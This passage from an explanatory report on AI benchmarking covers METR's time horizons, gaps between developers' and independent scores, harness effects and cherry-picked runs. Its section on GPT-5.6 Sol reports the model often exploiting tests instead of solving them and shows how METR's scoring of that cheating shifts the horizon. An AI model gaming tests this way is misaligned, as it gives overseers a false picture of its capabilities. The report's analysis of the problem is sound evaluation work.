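A second check, called SIMEX, adds more noise to the human times. METR multiplied the times by random factors, refitted the curve, and measured how the horizon rose as the noise grew. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that doubling the variance of the noise raises the horizon by a little over half, so removing the noise lowers it by a little over a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Individual simulations ranged from no increase to a 150%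 increase, and METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of 0% to 60%.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
| All task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Short-task failures changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Same slope for every model | a little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
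| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

All of these estimates fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but they are all below 12 hours, so the headline figure looks closer to the top of the range that plausible analyses give than to the middle. The reductions overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined effect. For instance, once the slope is shared, adjusting for noise lowers the estimate by only another 6%.

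METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. To create its current suite, METR added 73 tasks to the old one, removed 15 and revised 53. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but comparisons on the same tasks showed that this had only a small effect. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, as expected if those intervals are wide enough to cover a different choice of tasks.

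### Is a task that takes ten times as long ten times as hard?

METR assumes, in fitting its curve, that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, using 26 models and all 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results and shared by all the models. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve did.

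Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty, made up of a part predicted from its human time, a part shared with other tasks in its family and a part specific to the task. Human time still predicted difficulty well. This supports METR's basic idea, but it is risky to treat hours as an evenly spaced scale of difficulty, especially beyond 30 hours, where there are no data to check whether the relationship stays linear.

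### The end of the ruler

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails. The suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, and METR measured human completion times for only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30.

If a model solves three of the five longest tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 23% to 88%, so tasks of that length could be well beyond the model's 50% horizon or well short of it. One more success would raise the observed rate from 60% to 80%. If the model solved every task in the suite, the fitting procedure would not produce a finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit slightly better.

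Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. Its curve predicts 37% success even on a 30-hour task, so the suite has no tasks that the model should nearly always fail. The upper end of its interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. It gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and noted on the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. "At least" can mislead a little, since the interval includes values well below 16 hours. It is best read as meaning that the suite can't distinguish between horizons above 16 hours.

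### One model, three horizons

The test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem, which was that the model often tried to exploit the tests instead of solving them. METR calls this cheating. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cases, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

METR published an estimate for each of three ways to score them:

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
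|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR's standard rule is to count attempts in which the model cheated as failures. That is sensible for measuring how often the model completes tasks as instructed. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the resulting time horizon of 11.3 hours probably underestimates what it could do.

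Counting the same attempts as successes has the opposite fault, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. This pushes the estimate far past the length of the longest task in the suite, where it has little meaning.

Excluding the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look more capable than it is. Excluding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

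The confidence interval for the standard rule doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use. Its upper end is 40 hours, while changing the rule moves the estimate to more than 270 hours. The bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and attempts, but an attempt that METR has marked as a failure stays a failure in every resample. More tasks would narrow all three intervals without bringing the estimates closer together. The uncertainty about the rule has to be reported separately, as METR did by publishing all three results.

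METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

### What critics say about single models

Many of METR's critics first object to the small number of tasks. One pointed out in a forum post that, during 2025, the best models' horizons moved through the 1-to-4-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Solving one or two more could noticeably change a model's estimate. The tasks' topics were also public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a developer could improve its result by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

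METR largely accepts the criticism about the number of tasks. One of the method's main authors wrote in a METR post on its limitations that the dataset was originally large enough but was becoming a problem as models improved. The author had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR told readers about Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

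The later check on private tasks addresses only part of the second complaint. The check makes it less likely that memorised solutions inflated most models' results, but training a model on the same kind of problem would improve its results on private tasks too.

Other critics objected that the intervals are too wide to separate models that are obviously different. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap considerably, although the models were released 15 months apart. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so the differences between models are generally significant. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon.

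The effect is the same as in a paired comparison of two models on one benchmark. Suppose each model's interval extends a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors were independent, one horizon would have to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant. With a correlation of 0.8, a ratio of about 1.6 would be enough. METR's reply is therefore reasonable for large gaps but not for small ones. In its own post, METR calls it pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

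### What they say about the trend

The long-run trend is also much firmer than any point on it, because an error that scales all the horizons equally doesn't change how fast they double. If every human time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. At that rate, even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given length less than two years later than the trend suggests.

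The critic who counted 14 tasks suspected that the logistic curve produces the trend almost automatically, and showed that the trend can be recovered from each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope, regardless of which tasks the model solved. METR staff answered that many other curves give the same trend and that the logistic form isn't essential. Both points can be true. The critic's result means that the horizon may add little to the overall success rate as a way to rank models, but success rates still had to rise for the trend to appear.

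Time horizons grow exponentially on each set of tasks, but the exact pace is less certain because it depends on the tasks. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. Since 2024, the doubling time on the new suite is 89 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

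Errors in the human times also matter most for the apparent acceleration. They change the doubling time only if they affect tasks of some lengths more than others. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed, only the newest models' horizons are inflated, and progress seems to speed up when it hasn't.

The shape of the trend matters even more for forecasting than its current speed. A forum author fitted four growth curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2: one exponential, two faster than exponential and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early models badly. The forum author then added the older models, and the fits were still hard to tell apart.

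METR's tracker gives other grounds for the exponential. An exponential fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and the results don't yet show the slowdown that a levelling curve would produce. This rules out some extreme alternatives, but not the milder curves in the reanalysis. The choice of curve can matter a lot for forecasts. In one forecasting model cited in METR's post on limitations, changing a single assumption about how growth speeds up moves the arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

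### Hours of whose work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin disputes the link between the tasks and real work, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its peers. METR itself had already listed many of the differences between its tasks and real work, including that the tasks rarely penalise mistakes.

The choice of people used to time the tasks can change the estimate more than most of the statistical problems. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real fixes from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer 12 hours, which someone who knows the project could finish in an hour or two.

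The estimated horizon depends on the type of work as well. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight. Models also did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance on these improved at a similar rate.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues, partly using OpenAI's internal figures, that the gap between METR-style forecasts and actual research is large and growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's suite, the curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 70% success on three-hour tasks.

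The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimated the task lengths and success rates for its own mix of work. But it supports Naam's point that a horizon from METR's suite is a poor guide to how much of a research job a model can take over. It is weaker evidence about growth, since OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled in seven months.

### After the ceiling

METR has begun to use other kinds of tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a set of arguments for the model to assess and a restricted version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model.

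*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is a broader update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update includes a new version of the time-horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

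In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful but did see progress, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

Longer tasks should help METR find the point where strong models start to fail. But they are expensive to time, and if their lengths are estimated, errors in human times will matter more than before. Open-ended tasks also create a new version of the scoring problem, because people have to judge the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

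## How far do developers' own scores differ from independent ones?

METR itself runs the tests behind its time horizons. On most other benchmarks, the first score a reader sees comes from the model's developer. Outsiders can check that score by running the same test, but two large comparisons of developers' and outsiders' results seem to contradict each other.

### Eight models on the same 198 questions

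Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and looked up the developer's score in the launch post, paper or model documentation.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
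| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had published no GPQA score, so the figure in its row comes from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed.

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the developer's score and the independent one by the standard error of that difference. The largest ratio was 1, below the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

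The test was very unlikely to find a difference, because it would have flagged Grok 4 only for a gap of more than 3.9 points and Opus 4.1 only for one of more than 6.3. Its standard error includes variation from the choice of questions, but both scores came from the same 198 questions, so only random variation in the answers can make two runs of the same model in the same set-up differ.

GPT-5's row shows how much this matters. At a score of 84.5%, one attempt per question gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch AI's standard error is 2.2 points because it averages several runs. If it averaged 16, the formula from the section on repeated attempts gives a variance of about 0.04 within questions and about 0.09 between them. Only the variance within questions matters here. If OpenAI had also averaged 16 runs, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 0.5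 points, and the gap of 1.2 points would be significant. The standard error would be 1.4 points if OpenAI had run the test only once, and the gap would not be significant.

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, a pattern that testing each model separately also hides. Across all seven, the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, there would be about a 6% chance of six or more being higher. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, gives p = 0.02 and a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average gap.

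The table is good evidence against large inflation on GPQA Diamond. With only seven models, it is weak evidence that developers' scores are biased upward by about a point, and the gap doesn't show whose scores are wrong. Developers may know which settings suit their models, or they may publish the better of two runs. Epoch AI may also have tested some models in a slightly worse set-up, a bias it acknowledges its method would miss.

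### An audit of 100,000 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) merged public results from leaderboards, papers and testing software into one database. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Often, the only available scores for a model come from outsiders. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of the 401 models had only outside results, 6 had only their developer's and 12 had both. A comparison like Epoch AI's was therefore possible for only 12 models, even though MMLU-Pro is one of the best-covered benchmarks.

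When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores often disagreed. The audit found gaps of more than 5% of the metric's range (5 points on a percentage scale) in 94 of 181 such groups, or 51.9%. Reuel and colleagues also give a far lower figure, 7.2%, but that is a share of all the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporting party. Many of those probably contain no two scores on the same metric, so the low rate is weak evidence of agreement.

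The 51.9% figure doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate, because the groups include pairs of outside testers and the audit doesn't count how often the developer's score was higher. The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance. On a 15-question mathematics contest, one extra correct answer adds 6.7 points, which is enough to trigger the flag.

Some of the gaps may also come from comparing scores for different tests or models. The audit's software has to identify which labels refer to the same test, and in a manual check it got 77.4% of benchmark names right. One flagged gap is between two MMLU-Pro scores for Meta's Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 models vary widely in size, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones.

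Readers rarely have the settings they need to explain a gap between scores. When results were grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of the groups in the database lacked at least one of the temperature, the maximum answer length or, for agent tests, the extra details the database requires. The database never had the evaluation plan or the run limits for agent tests. In 180 cases with reports from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

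These figures may understate how much developers disclose, because a setting can appear in a company's technical report without reaching the database. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 of these reports, all for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only 8 included any test by a third party. In 22, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports, so a model's lead could reflect a difference in test procedure. In another 8, the developer reran every rival model in a single set-up, as Mistral did for its 7B model.

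### Why both findings can hold

The audit's 5-point rule would flag none of the models in Epoch AI's table. On GPQA Diamond, testers have little to decide beyond the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for reading off the chosen letter. The scores mostly agree even though Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in four popular pieces of testing software, along with several different prompts.

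Testers have far more settings to choose in an agent test, including the tools, memory, time limit and number of tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold alone can make two careful testers' scores differ by more than 5 points.

The audit's own data give this explanation some support. On MMLU-Pro, which is also a set of plain questions, 166 models had results from more than one organisation, and the audit flagged a disagreement for only 6. But GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, so question sets can produce disagreements too. Epoch AI's table also covers only prominent models, which Epoch AI tested with some care, whereas the audit includes whatever results its tools can collect.

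Agent benchmarks are the type most likely to have only the developer's score, and their scores also depend more on the set-up than those of other benchmarks. On agent benchmarks, 15.1% of the combinations have a score only from the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

### o3 on FrontierMath

To interpret a gap between two scores, a reader has to know how the tests differed. The best-known gap began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports the claim that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which most rivals solved around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, reported that the released model scored about 10% in its own test.

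Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two scores have standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so a 15-point gap is about four times its own standard error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three other reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power, and it ran a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025.

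The choice of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solved, and 10% on 290 means about 29. Even if OpenAI's 180 included all 29, plus the ten public problems that Epoch AI leaves out of its scores, and o3 solved those ten too, the total would be only about 39. This assumes that all 180 problems stayed in the benchmark unchanged.

Computing power is a more likely explanation for the gap. At the launch, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, linked the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%, but the higher score was more widely repeated.

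The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release o3 on its own puzzles, said the public version was a different model tuned for chat and product use, and that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Candid.Technology quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying that the company had optimised the model for cost and general usefulness. When ARC Prize tested the released model, it did significantly worse than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Because the same tester evaluated both versions, this drop is better evidence of a real change than the FrontierMath gap is.

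Model and computing budget changed together, so nobody can divide the 15 points between them without running the December version again. The launch score may well have been an accurate measurement of a system that customers never got. (OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, which is a separate worry.)

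A smaller model, o3-mini, had already shown a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's evaluation and 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Old scores aren't strictly comparable with new ones because Epoch AI has since cut FrontierMath from 350 problems to 338.

### Two scores for Astra from one tester

An outside organisation, ARC Prize, produced both the high and the low score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, scored by how efficiently a model plays compared with people.

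ARC Prize ran the games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
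|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. An earlier OpenAI post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), suggests a possible cause. It found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move but kept its visible notes. A model that doesn't reason in private may put more of its plan in those notes, where it remains available for later moves. Nobody has tested this for Astra, and the difference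 may be partly due to chance.

OpenAI wrote that post to argue that the official harness had understated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, use both settings, so a test without those settings doesn't measure what customers get. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair, and that a truly general system should cope with it.

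Testing every model with the same harness can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on its past reasoning. But if each company supplies its own adapter, a model's lead may come partly from the adapter. ARC Prize's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, now treats scores from the two setups as measuring different things and labels them separately.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's settings, circulated widely alongside Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large advance. With OpenAI's settings for both, they are 99.9% and 38.3%, although Sol's score comes from the public games, which seem to be somewhat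 easier. Astra leads by about 55 points on the Standard harness and 62 with OpenAI's settings, but its score is about eight times Sol's on the former and less than three times with the latter.

Other companies' models can gain just as much from a harness. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with one from Nvidia. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI also changed several scores in its launch post after publishing it.

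### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US government

The disagreements over DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, include one about its score on a single benchmark and one about how far it trails the best American models. These two need separate explanations.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.6%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured 74%. The difference between two single runs of an agent on this benchmark might have a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 points from chance alone, judging by the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in other models. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 6.6-point gap.

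CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. CAISI got 90%, and DeepSeek's figure was 90.1%, according to the newsletter *Model Drop*. The model was evidently working, so the agent set-up is the remaining explanation for the gap on SWE-bench Verified. For that benchmark, CAISI used a simple general-purpose agent and a budget of 500,000 tokens, weighted by type. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

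A harness that lowered every model's score equally would not change the gaps between models. But the best rival in DeepSeek's table led DeepSeek's model by only 0.2 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 led it by 5 points in CAISI's results. Either CAISI's set-up suits DeepSeek's model less well than it suits Anthropic's, or DeepSeek's set-up suited its own model unusually well. The two scores don't show which explanation is right.

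The estimated gap between DeepSeek and the leading models depends on which tests are counted. DeepSeek put it at "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, while CAISI put it at about 8 months. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report would imply a gap of only about 2 months, which is smaller than the company itself claimed.

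CAISI made its estimate using a version of item response theory that gives every item the same discrimination. It fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally, on a scale where each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, close to GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

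These are CAISI's results on the nine benchmarks that DeepSeek's model took:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
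| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

In science and mathematics, CAISI's own data also show the model level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek reported. The lag comes from the last four rows. Two of these, hacking and abstract puzzles, are the model's only tests in their subjects, so a few hundred tasks strongly affect the overall estimate. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

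The 28-point margin does not account for any of this. The American frontier rose roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal about half a month of progress. Giving more weight to mathematics and less to hacking could change the lag by much more than that.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But a tester independent of the developer can still have interests of its own, and CAISI is a US government body judging a rival country's model. The Decoder suspects a political agenda. It points to an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap between the US and China has stayed roughly constant, whereas CAISI's chart shows it widening. That objection applies more to the trend than to the eight-month figure.

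### When the outside score is too low

Outside testers also make mistakes that developers, who run their models on their own systems, are less likely to make. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath soon after its release, connection errors persisted through every retry on 10 of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI marked those problems as wrong. The model scored 38%. If it would have solved those ten at the same rate as the others, the errors lowered its score by about one point.

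A tight token limit can distort scores more. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit per FrontierMath problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran only some recent, strong models, so some older scores still reflect the lower limit.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards were the obstacle. Software screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. API customers got a refusal and could choose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

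The testing company Vals AI published scores under two rules for handling refusals. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When every refusal counted as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

The two numbers differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of all questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so neither number is Fable 5's own accuracy. CAISI measured about 91% accuracy on the full test for Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.8 does equally well on the refused questions, Fable 5 refused about 41% of all questions and answered about 95% of the rest correctly. But the rest are not a random sample, since the safeguards targeted biology and chemistry, so the 95% is weak evidence of how good the model is at those subjects.

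The scoring rule made little difference to Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but an average over many benchmarks can hide a large drop in one subject. Artificial Analysis published only a blended score, in which Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted about 35% of the tasks, sometimes halfway through. Only a separate log recorded the interruptions, so a tester who read just the answers would have credited every answer to Fable 5. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 22.0% on all tasks. GPT-5.5, Fable 5's closest rival, scored higher on both measures.

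Customers need the score that includes refusals and substitutions, because that reflects the service they get. The version without these safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, was not publicly available, so these testers could not measure the underlying model's capabilities.

ARC Prize published no verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not share its private puzzles on those terms.

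## How much does choosing which results to publish inflate them?

Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond averaged about a point higher than Epoch AI's. A developer could create a gap of that size by running the test a few times and publishing the best result, even if every run was measured correctly.

### The best of several equally good runs

Suppose a developer runs one model twice on the same test with the same set-up, so the two scores differ only by luck. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average size of the gap is 0.80 times its standard deviation, or 1.13s. The higher score is therefore 0.56s too high on average.

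With k runs, the probability that all of them fall below a given score is the probability for one run raised to the power k. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected excess of the best run over the model's true average:

| Runs | Excess, in run-to-run standard deviations | Excess if the deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
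| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

When a developer publishes the best of several runs, most of the inflation comes from the first few. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs for agents on SWE-bench Verified, so the best of ten runs would be 1.1 to 2.8 points too high. On GPQA Diamond, random variation in the answers of a model like GPT-5 produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and publishing the best of three runs would add 1.2 points. That is about the gap between developers' scores and Epoch AI's, though it doesn't show that any developer published its best run. On a 15-question contest with the same random variation per question, publishing the best of five runs would add 6 points.

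An inflated score can also look dependable. The standard deviation of the best of ten runs is only 0.59 times that of a single run (s), so a developer who did another ten runs and took the best would get a similar score. But an interval of 1.96s either side of that score would contain the true average only 78% of the time, instead of 95%.

### When the winner really is better

When a developer chooses among settings, such as prompts or levels of reasoning effort, part of the winner's lead may be real. Let t be the standard deviation of the real differences between settings, and c the multiplier from the middle column of the table. On average, the best-scoring setting beats the average setting by

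c × √(t² + s²)

and luck accounts for a share s²/(t² + s²) of that lead. With ten settings and 2 points for both t and s, the lead is 4.4 points. Half of it, 2.2 points, would disappear if the developer ran the winning setting again.

Searching for the setting that gives the best score is ordinary elicitation. It is legitimate if the developer names the setting, customers can use it, and the published score comes from a fresh run. The same goes for choosing among variants of a model, since a developer has to release one of them, but the published score must come from the variant it releases.

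Publishing the best of several runs of one unchanged model is harder to defend, because the amount by which it exceeds the average is entirely luck. Readers can subtract that excess if the number of runs is disclosed, but publishing the average would make the correction unnecessary.

A company that chooses among benchmarks can fairly advertise what its model does well, provided it also lists the other tests it ran.

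### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score, like a chess rating. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went straight to second place, which puzzled users who had tried it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Skila AI, a minor technology site, reports that the experimental version scored 1417 and the public version ranked 32nd.

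Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. They identified these by collecting random battles from the site between January and March 2025. Google had 10 private variants, and academic laboratories had none. The Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

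Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

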